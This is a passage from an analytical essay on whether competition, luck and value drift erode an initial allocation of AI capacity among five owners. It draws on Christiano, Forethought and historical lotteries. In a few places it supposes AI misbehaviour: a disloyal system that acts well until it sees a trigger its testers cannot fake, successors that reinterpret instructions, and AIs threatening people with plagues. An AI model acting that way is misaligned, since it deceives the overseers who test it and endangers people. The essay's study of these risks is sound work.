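The changes in accuracy are better evidence of selection than the loss of lineages is. Luck alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages in the control. The market that charged for text replaced agents at almost the same rate but eliminated nearly 19, and in eight of its ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. However, that market also copied only the five most profitable agents, which would have eliminated lineages faster than in the control even if profits had been pure luck.

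Selection was fast because agents differed greatly in their chances of survival. In the market that charged for text, an agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that used fewer than 100 tokens could never go bankrupt. In the other market, an agent had to be right at least four times out of five to avoid losing money in the long run. N times s was therefore far above 1, even with 20 agents. The experiment confirms that selection can be strong in a small population, but it did not test the weak disadvantages for which luck should dominate.

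The loss of accuracy matters to the reformer because accuracy had no price in that market. Agents that wrote less cost less to run but made more mistakes, so selection for short answers removed accurate agents as a side effect. An owner's good values could disappear in the same way if they usually accompany a habit that puts the owner at a disadvantage, even if the values themselves do not.

The analogy with owners is weak in other respects. Turnover was part of the design. The market that charged for text had about 50 replacements among 20 agents, or 2.5 for each place in the population. If owners lasted 50 years each, that much turnover would take about 125 years, and if they lasted 10,000 years, it would take 25,000. An owner with a fifth of the world's AI capacity might also have enough reserves to survive losses for far longer than five rounds. Unlike the agents, it could also see which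 rivals were prospering and copy what they did.

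## Whether an owner's values affect its growth

The models so far assume that the likeable owner is at a disadvantage. But if a rival grows faster because it reinvests more or runs its data centres better, the likeable owner can do the same and spend the gains on its own aims later. If every owner could copy every useful strategy, r would equal 1 whatever an owner's values, and values would be neutral even among thousands of owners.

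### Why owners with different aims might act alike

Christiano made this argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Suppose one owner wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first should gather resources as fast as its rival, or join with others to stop the rival's expansion, and only then make people happy, because otherwise the rival could take everything. Christiano concludes that natural selection should not favor any values over others among true *consequentialists*, meaning owners that work backwards from the outcome they want.

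History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals follow drives that happen to make them survive and multiply, rather than planning backwards from distant goals, so selection acts directly on what they want. Organisations plan only a little better. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand without compromising the aims that expansion is meant to serve. The second, which his later essay also gives, is that people and organisations pass on their values badly. Owners with obedient AI might avoid both problems.

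In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano named the idea and stated it more exactly, for competition between people and AI systems that don't share their aims. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long run, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, so that the group can decide later what to use it for. Jessica Taylor had earlier argued from the same symmetry. If the AI systems hold 1% of all resources, people can divide the other 99% among 99 groups that each do as well as the AI systems, and can expect to keep 99% of the influence. Applied to owners, the argument implies that each can expect to keep its initial share.

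The name comes from game theory. In some games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. The argument requires that an owner be able to find plans as good as its rivals' at the same time as they do. Imitating rivals isn't enough, because an owner that waited to see a surprise attack before copying it would already have lost.

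Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a default. It fits the accumulation of money and machines best and alliances less well. An owner can favour trading partners who share its values, and a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way round. Such favouritism would help the reformer's second likeable owner, an effect that none of the earlier models included. The two likeable owners could share discoveries without worrying about how their partner would use them, while the remaining three owners would each be alone, so doubling the likeable share would more than double its prospects.

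### Goals that are hard to hand over

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reader's comment on the essay, traces most of them to three causes: influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, rivals can gain by destroying things as well as acquiring them, and people want more than influence.

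Christiano thinks the most important failure is that people may be unable to make AI systems serve their goals at all. The five-owner case assumes they can, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied to the essay with an objection that applies even to obedient machines. An AI pursuing its own goal can plan centuries ahead without asking anyone, while an obedient AI depends on what its owner understands and approves. Dai compares the owner to a chess player who can see that a superhuman opponent is taking better positions but can't do the same without letting a machine choose every move.

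Christiano answered that the owner can leave the planning to its AI, telling it to gather whatever will prove useful and to keep the owner in control of what it gathers. If rivals are gathering something better, an AI that understands this should gather it too. Dai doubted that an AI could plan so freely and still be obedient in the sense that makes it safe.

Among owners whose machines all obey, the objection matters only if some can delegate more than others. The dividend owner probably can, because its goal is a number and it can check the accounts every quarter. The likeable owner wants people to live well, which is much harder to specify or measure, so it has to intervene more often. The reader who grouped the exceptions argues that institutions and alliances are also easier to build around simple goals. Nobody has measured how large the effect is, but this kind of selection favours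 simple values over complicated ones, so anyone whose idea of a good future is complicated should expect it to favour worse values.

### Threats

Christiano also considers a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose.

If the threat works, the owner's share jumps from 1% to 50% in a single step, a bigger gain than luck would usually bring in centuries. The threat also gives an advantage to owners with worse values, since it is most credible from an owner that doesn't much mind if the world ends. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is. He was less worried about owners that only take reckless risks, because he thought someone trying to kill everyone is much more likely to do it than someone who is just careless.

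An owner's size also affects its growth. A small owner has less reason than a large one to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would ruin everybody, but it benefits just as much when others pay. This disadvantages the largest owner, whatever its values.

### Impatience

Some owners want to spend now, and would not copy a strategy of endless saving even if they could. Suppose AI lets capital grow by 30% a year. One owner reinvests all of its returns. Another reinvests 90% and spends the rest on causes it cares about today, so its capital grows by 27% a year. The ratio of the second owner's capital to the first's then falls by about 2.3% a year (1.27/1.30 ≈ 0.977). If they start with equal capital, the second owner has about half as much as the first after 30 years, or a third of their combined capital.

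This is a yearly disadvantage of 2.3%. If each owner's growth has a volatility of 30%, the disadvantage takes about 330 years to outweigh luck. At 15% volatility it takes about 80 years. If the owners pool their risks and cut volatility to 3%, it takes about three years.

Growth may end before then, because land, energy and matter must eventually run short. At 30% a year, capital grows a millionfold in 53 years. If growth stops after those 53 years, the second owner's share stops falling at 23%. Over that period, luck at 30% volatility typically moves the logarithm of the ratio of the two owners' capital two and a half times as far as the spending does. The spending would have the larger effect only if volatility were below about 12%.

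An owner that pays out as much as half its income falls behind by almost 12% a year. At 30% volatility, that gap outweighs luck after about 12 years. If the dividend owner spends this much, it will probably be the first to fade.

Selection against impatience changes which values prevail, but it doesn't favour worse ones. An owner that feeds the hungry today falls behind exactly as fast as one that spends the same amount on palaces. An owner's values matter through how soon it wants to spend, and good and bad values can both lead it to spend early.

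But patience also limits what an owner can do. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition constrains people more the further ahead they look. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the next year, but not the next few decades. An owner that wants to shape the distant future therefore has to match its thriftiest rival for as long as the rivalry lasts. It keeps its share by putting off acting on its values, and it may never get to act on them if the rivalry never ends.

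A reader of Hanson's essay draws the opposite lesson about where to put effort. If fierce competition leads to the same result whatever anyone does now, people should plan for mild competition, because that is the only case in which they can make a difference. This argument would support the reformer who wants a second likeable owner, but it leaves out the reformer's other option of making the competition milder.

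### Dependants

A likeable owner may have to support people who cannot support themselves. How much this slows its growth depends on whether the bill grows along with the owner. Suppose again that capital grows by 30% a year and the two owners start with equal shares. The table compares an owner that always spends 10% of its income with one whose bill starts at 10% of its income and then stays at that amount.

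| Years | Share if it always spends 10% of its income | Share if it pays a fixed bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 48% |
| 30 | 33% | 47% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% |

Paying the fixed bill is equivalent to putting a tenth of the owner's capital into a fund at the start and covering the bill from the returns. The owner then uses the other nine tenths to compete on equal terms. Keeping a fixed number of people alive and comfortable therefore takes very little of an owner's capital in a fast-growing world. Creating more people as capacity grows, or giving existing people a constant fraction of everything, slows the owner's growth as much as any other form of impatience.

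Dependants are also easy to threaten. Christiano points out that an AI that cares nothing for people could gain an advantage over them by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on. He adds that machines could instead be the more vulnerable side, since they rely on complicated infrastructure of their own. He also thinks an owner could, in an extreme case, put people into cold storage and revive them later, although most people would hate a world where that was necessary.

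All five owners probably care about some human beings, so they all share this weakness. It is greater for owners with wider concern, because there are more people to threaten. One bunker could protect the founder's family, while an owner that cares about everybody has billions of people to protect. The weakness therefore favours owners with worse values, at least for readers who think wide concern is good.

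Whether a likeable owner's weakness against threats outweighs luck depends on how often threats decide a contest. If threats make that owner 25% more likely to fail than each of its rivals, it has a 20% disadvantage, the level at which selection begins to matter about as much as luck among five owners. If attacking takes so many resources that nobody tries it, the owner's only loss from this weakness is what it spends on shelters.

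### Moral constraints

The likeable owner may also refuse to lie, break treaties or run cruel experiments because it considers these things wrong in themselves. It then can't copy a rival that does them and make up for it later. Dai suggests that the most productive AI systems might be ones that suffer, or that a rival might deliberately build such systems so that kinder owners can't copy it. Christiano replied that it isn't clear whether this is possible.

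The likeable owner's values may slow its growth only slightly. If it turns down business that brings its rivals 5% of their income, and everybody's capital would otherwise grow by 30% a year, it falls behind by about 1.2% a year. Luck at 30% volatility would hide this for about 1,300 years. A constraint that matters only in a crisis could hurt the owner's chances far more. If refusing to strike first makes it twice as likely as its rivals to fail, its chance of fixation drops from 20% to 3%.

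Some constraints may even help an owner grow. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that kindness, honesty and anger at cheats arose from harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Millidge expects competing AI systems to develop similar values, but only if they have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and can all gain from trade.

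Five equal owners who deal with one another for centuries meet these conditions unusually well. An owner known to keep its word could get better terms than a known liar, so its honesty would be an advantage. But the conditions may not last. Once luck has given one owner most of the capacity, it has less need of the others' trust. Millidge also notes that rules such as "do not steal" are useful because people can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. An owner with enough computing power might be able to calculate this. It could then keep its promises only as long as that benefited it, and still have a reputation for honesty.

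Reputation also gives an owner a reason to treat others well only if they can reward or punish it. That includes the other four owners, but not animals or powerless people. Selection may therefore act against moral concern for the weak, but not against moral dealings among equals.

### The cost of keeping successors faithful

Saving now and spending later works only if whoever spends the savings still shares the owner's values. A careful owner therefore has to check each new generation of AI managers before handing over control. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip these checks. It can also found distant branches without worrying that they will break away, and try unfamiliar designs that nobody knows how to test.

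How much an owner loses by being careful depends on whether the delays add up. If capital grows by 30% a year and the careful owner is always one month behind its rival, its capital is about 2% smaller than it would have been, which hardly matters. But if each generation of managers has to design the next, and testing makes every twelve months of progress take thirteen, the careful owner loses a further 2% every year. Luck would outweigh this loss for more than 400 years at 30% volatility, but for only about four years at 3%.

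Christiano's assumption is weaker here than those numbers suggest, because the problem remains as machines become more capable. More capable machines are better at checking their successors, but the successors are also harder to check. An owner may lose its share if it keeps testing, but it may lose its values if it trusts its methods and stops. Obedient AI reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a system can obey today's instructions and still design a successor that interprets them differently.

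This pressure works equally against good and bad owners if they insist on successors who share their values. It favours owners that will accept almost any successor. If such owners win, competition will have selected for values that are easily replaced, whether those values are good or bad.

### Owners that value growth itself

Most of these disadvantages are limited because the rival also wants its resources for something. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more difficult rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. In his example, it burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. No owner that wanted to use the galaxy, whether for happy people or paperclips, would do the same.

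Bargaining with a locust doesn't help either, because it wants to burn the galaxies. Two owners that want to use the galaxies would both lose by burning them, so they have a reason to agree not to. Carlsmith separates competition with a locust from negative-sum competition, in which every side would prefer an available agreement. An owner that loves weapons would likewise not prefer an agreement to avoid an arms race.

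A small advantage can be decisive in this race, because the first to arrive takes everything. Suppose the likeable owner leaves a year before the locust, but the locust travels 1% faster. The locust catches up after the likeable owner has travelled for about 101 years, and reaches everything further along the route first. Luck could delay the locust, but would have to keep delaying it to offset its speed. Under defence dominance, though, the likeable owner keeps whatever it reached before being overtaken.

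By most people's standards this is selection for worse values. Carlsmith is less sure that the result would be worthless, since a successful locust would have to be highly intelligent and keep learning, and might be conscious. He also concedes that the example is slightly unfair, because anyone who can choose a rival from all possible values will find one that beats the likeable owner at something. The more important question is whether such a rival will ever hold any AI.

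None of the five owners is a locust at the start, and, as in Lo and Zhao's model, selection cannot favour a type that isn't there. But an owner may become one if it begins to value for its own sake what it first wanted as a means, as a company founded to make something useful can end up pursuing only size. Keeping the first locust out depends partly on the initial allocation, but it also requires rules about what existing owners may create or become. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some control of this kind, but this frightens him because an authority able to prevent every dangerous set of values could also prevent good ones.

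### Whether patience favours altruists

Christiano drew a hopeful conclusion from his 2013 argument. If selection favours patience but no other value, selfish wishes should lose influence, because most of them are about a person's own near future. People's wishes for the distant future would remain, and he expected these to resemble the moral views they profess. He guessed that, by his own standards, a future that reflected everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one that reflected his alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also suggested that people's concern tends to widen once their basic needs are met. He acknowledged that he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals.

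Christiano thought that altruists might produce most of the value in the world with only 1% of its resources, since selfish people have little reason to create large and happy populations. He therefore advised worrying less about who wins and more about avoiding disruptions along the way. In the comments, a reader objected that organisations able to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive the competition. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by some irreversible act, such as killing everybody else. But he agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not dealt with this.

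In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) objects that fanatics are patient too. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have cared intensely about what the world would look like after them. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation, in which a group's share rises when it grows faster than the average. Altruists who care about the long term start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for people who care only about the short term. With only these two groups, the altruists reach 60% within ten years. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% and have a growth rate of 1.8. With fanatics included, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% after about eight years and falls back to near 1% by year 20.

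Crawford chose these rates for illustration and considers it implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than altruists. A fanatical group that grows faster only in bursts may not outgrow them. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns at a growth rate of 2 and otherwise have a rate of 0.8, while altruists stay at 1.5. At any time, one of the fanatical groups is growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists end up ahead of all ten.

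The growth rates also come from movements that grow by winning converts, whereas AI owners grow mainly by investing. But a fanatical owner doesn't need to grow faster than the others to survive. If it is as patient as they are, selection for patience will never remove it.

Crawford's other objection is that altruists may hesitate while fanatics, or people who care only about the present, take drastic steps. People who care about the whole future have more reason to fear an irreversible mistake, including imposing values they would later reject. But altruists may also judge evidence better and find allies more easily. Crawford thinks nobody can put a well-founded probability on which of these effects will be larger.

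With only five owners, Christiano's hope depends on which of them are patient. He was averaging over the long-term wishes of everyone alive, and five owners are too few to represent everyone. Suppose the dividend owner and the founder's family lose their shares by spending heavily, while the owners devoted to the nation and the creed are as patient as the likeable one. Leaving luck aside, the likeable owner's share rises from a fifth to a third, and selection then stops because the three remaining owners are equally patient.

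A reformer who can replace one owner with a second likeable one should therefore replace a rival that is both patient and bad. Replacing the dividend owner would bring the likeable share to a half once the family has faded, while replacing the creed would bring it to two thirds, because the dividend owner was going to fade anyway.

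## Whether owners keep the values they start with

A second likeable owner helps the reformer only while that owner and its successors keep their values, which they may lose even without a rival or bad luck.

### A model of value change

In a simple model, owners have either good or bad values, and each owner has the same probability m of switching in each round. A round is any occasion on which values might change, such as a succession or a redesign of the owner's AI managers. If a share p of AI capacity serves good values now, the expected share next round is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m, the part that stays good plus the part that becomes good. This expected share differs from one half by (1 − 2m)(p − 1/2). Any lead over an even split therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2m each round, and so does the gap between any two starting points.

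After 100 rounds, 13% of an initial lead remains if m is 1%, and 82% remains if m is 0.1%. If a reformer raises the good share from 20% to 40%, the expected gain after 100 rounds falls from 20 percentage points to 2.7 when m is 1%, and to 16 when m is 0.1%. For half the gain to last a million rounds, m would have to be about one in three million.

The two switching rates can differ. If good owners turn bad with probability 1.5% a round and bad owners turn good with probability 0.5%, the flows balance when 25% of AI capacity serves good values. The share moves towards that level from any starting point. After 100 rounds, a world that began 80% good is 32% good, and one that began 20% good is 24% good. Halving the rate at which good owners turn bad would raise the long-run share from 25% to 40%, whatever the initial share.

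Even when owners' values change at random, the change can work against likeable values. If the likeable values are one set among ten, and an owner that changes its values is equally likely to adopt any of the other nine sets, the likeable set's long-run share is 10%.

Value change also makes fixation less final. Under fair replacement among five owners, one wins by luck after only about two replacements per owner, so a 1% chance of change has little effect before then. But the winner's values can keep changing, and at m = 1%, a good owner that holds everything has only a 57% chance of being good 100 rounds later.

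### Heirs, arguments and advisers

The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names that described them as everlasting. After his death, the old worship gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses the case to show that some rulers want lasting influence but lack the means to secure it.

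Judgements differ on how much the deaths of dictators matter. Bryan Caplan, an economist, argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power in other ways, but the largest changes follow the few who die in office.

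Owners can also change their values during their lifetimes. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Outside pressure can also change values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church. When the US government pressed the Church to give up polygamy, its president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

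Forethought also raises the possibility that some ideas are so persuasive that almost anyone who considers them adopts them and then stops questioning them. Rivals with capable AI would have good reason to look for them. If one owner found such an idea and spread it to the other four, their original values would no longer matter.

An owner will probably hear most arguments through its AI advisers. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. An owner that does the same will change its values less, but it will also miss corrections it needs. Even an obedient adviser has some influence, because instructions rarely specify which objection to raise first or which of the owner's contradictory wishes to treat as the mistake. Two owners that start with the same values could therefore end up with very different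 ones if their advisers were trained differently.

With enough AI, an owner could also run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. If all careful thinkers reached the same moral views, the initial allocation of AI would matter little among owners willing to reflect and act on the result. Forethought doubts that they would. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and people whose views are close now may end up far apart after much more of it. Two owners might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which possible experience is the happiest. If there is one correct morality, it might seem so alien that most people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. Finnveden and colleagues leave open the possibility of convergence, in which case only institutions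 that refused to pursue some philosophical questions could keep their differences.

### What power does to its holder

On an optimistic view, secure power would improve most owners. Past rulers did much of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. They could be killed if they lost power, they needed their subjects' labour, and their courtiers lied to them. An owner with obedient AI and no rivals would have none of these problems. It could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, so even weak goodwill would do a lot of good. Over centuries, honest advice and criticism would correct its mistakes. On this view, most people have more goodwill than malice, and the main danger is the rare owner who enjoys cruelty.

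The argument barely applies to five competing owners, since each still has four others to fear. It applies once one of them has won, or if defence is so much stronger than attack that all of them are safe.

Some evidence supports the part about fear. The review *On power and its corrupting effects* reports that people who might lose a powerful position show an unhealthy cardiovascular response. The record of dictatorships is less encouraging. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, finds that repression rises as one person gains more power. *The Personalist Penalty* finds that where autocracies' economies grow more slowly than democracies', the shortfall is mainly in autocracies that depend on one leader. An optimist can object that all these leaders could still be overthrown, but for the same reason no ruler has ever tested the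 theory.

The claim about cheap generosity is easier to check, because billionaires can already afford to give away a lot, and as a group they give far less than they could. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting any poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

Psychologists have studied power mostly by giving people a little of it for a short time. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The effect depended on whether others could see the behaviour and on the kind of appeal. In the experiments reported in *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people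 in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their reputation.

A larger review by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, covering more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, suggests why the results differ. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports their finding that power makes people readier to act, chiefly by changing how they feel. Power is associated with more helping and speaking up, but also with more aggression, risk-taking and sexual harassment. Sabey compares it to caffeine, saying it strengthens what is already there. If that holds for AI owners, power widens the difference between good and bad owners, so who gets AI first matters more than it would if power corrupted everybody equally.

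The people who seek power may also already be worse than average. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) asked 179 employees to throw a virtual die five times and report the total. A total of 14 or more would qualify them for better-paid work. The researchers had programmed the throws to add up to 12, so the roughly 35% of employees who claimed at least 14 lied. Those with power at work were more likely to cheat, and they also scored higher on dominance, a tendency to be forceful and insist on getting one's way. Once the researchers took dominance and prestige into account, the link between power and cheating was no longer statistically significant. Kim and Guinote conclude that dishonest people may seek power rather than learn dishonesty from it. However, the estimated effect of power fell by only about a sixth, so power itself may still cause some of the cheating.

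Several writers give reasons to expect that people who control AI may have bad values and keep them. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power, and *What is malevolence* extends this argument to people in control of transformative AI. Forethought adds that a dictator never has to hear opposing views, which removes one of the usual causes of moral progress. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one contributor argues that a conqueror who is not a fanatic might be open to reflection, but a fanatic would not. By that reasoning, fanatical owners would be the least likely to improve their values over time.

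None of these studies followed anyone who held unrivalled power for centuries. They give the reformer some reason to expect that an owner who fought for its position starts with worse values than the average person, and little reason to expect that power will raise those values to the average.

### Constitutions that machines enforce

An owner that wants to keep its values could train an AI to understand a constitution and have no goal except enforcing it. The owner would put that AI in charge of its police and military machines and store copies in many places. A stored mind preserves more than a written text because it can answer new questions, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. If later versions of the AI learn so much that their loyalty comes into doubt, the owner can start up the original and have it judge them. Forethought compares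 this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Keeping the stored copies intact is fairly easy, because computers can detect and correct damaged data. But an undamaged system can still change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues propose, as one remedy, having several systems judge each question separately and following the majority. If each system has a 1% chance of having changed, independently of the others, a majority will have changed about 0.03% of the time with three systems and about 0.001% of the time with five. An institution that reset all five after every round would cut m from 1% to 0.001%, and an initial lead would last about a thousand times as long.

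This works only if the systems change for separate reasons. An argument that sways one copy may well sway them all. If a tenth of changes have such a common cause, m can't fall below 0.1%, however many copies vote. The institution could present the evidence to each copy in a different order, or show a summary of the reasoning to less-informed copies and see whether they object. But a good decision can sound terrible in summary to someone who doesn't know the facts. A disloyal system might also behave well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Tools for reading the system's internal computations might reveal the plan, if they were good enough.

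As a last resort, the institution could ban troublesome arguments, or stop philosophy and technology altogether. It would then keep its mistakes along with its values, and if it stopped technology too early, it might not leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. The constitution could also fail because its rules conflict. An AI required to stay in power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone would have to break one of those rules if people came to want a different government.

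Finnveden and colleagues think an institution like this could last for millions of years, but they assume it has no serious rivals. Such an institution can test its AI slowly and stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. None of the five equal owners is in that position, and the one that tested most carefully would fall behind. The five could instead agree on a treaty enforced by AI systems. Each would need to verify that the others' police and military machines obeyed the treaty, which would require advances in understanding how AI systems work inside.

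### Long lives, designed heirs and edited minds

Forethought imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A ruler who lived that way for 10,000 years would not need a successor, but persuasion or reflection could still change its mind during that time. The copies might also fall out with one another if each wanted itself to be in charge.

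An owner willing to die or hand over control could choose what its successors want. It could also design a population that sincerely approved of its rule, so it would need no secret police. Even an imperfect handover might preserve the owner's aims better than ordinary inheritance. If each human generation keeps 95% of the last one's aims, only 36% survive after 20 generations. An owner might therefore prefer to hand over once, to a machine that shares 80% of its aims and never needs a successor. This would go wrong if the machine changed later, or if the missing 20% mattered most. It would also remove one possible source of progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them, and the same may be true of morality.

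Owners might also edit their own values. A believer could make its faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make its loyalty permanent to prove how deep it was. An owner that wanted to obey a certain teacher, and wanted to go on wanting this, would have a reason to protect that preference. Such edits would require very precise control over a mind, which would be easier with a digital mind than with a brain. The danger comes when the edit is made, because a small mistake might never be undone.

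Self-editing also makes value change one-way, because an open-minded owner can become a fanatic with fixed values, who then can't change back. If each open-minded owner has a 0.1% chance per round of becoming a fanatic, about 37% are still open-minded after 1,000 rounds, and eventually none are. Open-minded owners can avoid this only by making some of their own safeguards permanent.

### Entrenchment in steps

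An owner doesn't need all these methods at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". According to Finnveden and colleagues, working in steps spreads the cost, allows time for the technology to improve, and lets the owner put off deciding exactly what to make permanent.

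Making each step longer won't keep the government in power forever if the risk in each step stays the same. If that risk is 10%, and every step lasts twice as long as the one before, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps, or about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% but halves with each step, it has an 81% chance of never losing power. The plan can therefore fail if some danger doesn't shrink, such as an equally capable rival or a division among the leaders.

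How much of the initial allocation survives depends on whether lock-in or value change comes first, because a late lock-in preserves whatever values the owners have drifted into by then. If all values have a probability h of becoming permanent each round, and m is the rate of value change, then on average about h/(h + 2m) of an initial lead survives until lock-in. With h at 1%, a third of the lead survives when m is 1%, and 83% survives when m is 0.1%.

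### Owners that mean to change their minds

The model counts every switch away from good values as a loss, which is misleading for an owner that intends to go on thinking. For example, the likeable owner might suspect that it cares too little about animals, plan a century of open debate, and promise to follow the result. If the debate changes its aims, it will still have done what it set out to do, because it meant to preserve a method of changing its values instead of a fixed list. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

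Protecting a method for choosing values requires much of the same protection as a fixed list of values. Stored copies of the original system would check whether the debate had stayed open and whether anyone had rigged it. They would have to accept an honest result even if the original owner would have disliked it. This gives rivals an opportunity that a fixed list would not, because anyone who can secretly steer the debate can redirect all of the owner's AI capacity without taking any of it.

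Even with a method, the owner has to choose how much weight to give its first intuitions, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far its conclusion may depart from where it began. Two owners that want the same things today could make these choices differently and end up with very different values. The reformer should therefore ask a prospective owner how it would choose its advisers and what could change its mind, as well as what it wants now.

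## What happened after past one-off allocations

Governments have occasionally handed out valuable assets all at once, by lottery or by a simple rule. These cases show how long a first allocation lasted before anyone had AI that could preserve it. Lotteries give the clearest evidence because only luck separates winners from losers at the start.

### The Georgia land lottery

In 1832 the US state of Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery. The authorities later expelled the Cherokee on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Men aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years could enter once, and those with a wife or a child under 18 could enter twice. The state excluded Native Americans and black people, whether enslaved or free. Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum. They filled a second drum with 18,309 slips, each describing a 160-acre parcel, and enough blank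 slips to match the number of names. They then drew one slip from each drum at a time.

*Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2010) estimates that 98% of eligible men registered. Winners paid $18 to claim their land and could sell it immediately without seeing it. No full list of entrants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie used children's ages and birthplaces in the 1850 census to identify fathers who would have qualified. They found 14,306 such men and matched about one in eight to a published list of winners.

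Eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $748 richer than losers, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. A parcel was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, so the winners' average lead was still about as large as their prize. The models of fair luck also predict that a group keeps its lead on average.

The average hid large differences. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty?*, found that the poorest third of winners were about as poor as the poorest third of losers. At the 25th percentile of wealth, winners and losers both had $100. At the 75th, winners had $3,550 and losers $3,000. Winners who ended up poor had claimed their land about as often as other winners, so a failure to claim it doesn't explain their poverty. Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that some men were impatient, lacked the skill to run a farm or took reckless risks, but they cannot say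 which mattered most. The answer would matter to the reformer, because losing land through impatience is selection on what the holder wants, while losing it through lack of skill can happen to someone with any values.

The advantage did not visibly reach the next generation. About 34% of children went to school among both winners and losers. Wiley Webb, a poor maker of chairs and spinning wheels, was an exception. He won a parcel in a parallel lottery for gold-bearing land, sold it for $10,000, and used the money to buy a farm and two enslaved people and to educate his children. Bleakley and Ferrie traced about 12,000 sons of winners and losers to the 1870 census and about 15,000 to the 1880 census. Winners' sons were no richer, no more literate and in no better occupations than losers' sons. Winners' grandchildren were no more literate either, and were slightly less likely to be in school.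 The Civil War and the end of slavery don't explain this, since winners' sons were no richer in 1860.

The finding on sons' wealth is less precise than it sounds. An even split of the winnings would have given each child about $140. The 1870 figures cannot firmly rule out that winners' sons were still richer by that amount, adjusted for inflation, but they do rule out that the $140 had earned much more than 3% a year since 1850.

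In the same sample, fathers who were 10% richer had sons who were, on average, about 1% to 3% richer. If random wealth didn't produce that link, something else that runs in families probably did. The reformer should therefore be careful with evidence that large owners tend to stay large, because they may do so for the same reasons they became large, and a newcomer given the same capacity might not keep it.

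Other windfalls have had some lasting effects. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) compares the children of American homesteaders with and without oil on their land. Oil had no apparent effect on education, but it made children three percentage points more likely to live in a city later. The paper also cites research by Bulman and colleagues finding that parents' lottery wins modestly raised their children's college attendance.

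### Boundaries that outlasted the winners

Georgia gave away almost three quarters of its land in eight lotteries, and few winners stayed on their parcels. David Weiman estimates that in four counties the state opened in the 1820s, only about 12% of landowners had won the land they occupied. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) cites that figure but is about the size of the parcels, which ranged from 40 to 490 acres depending on the area.

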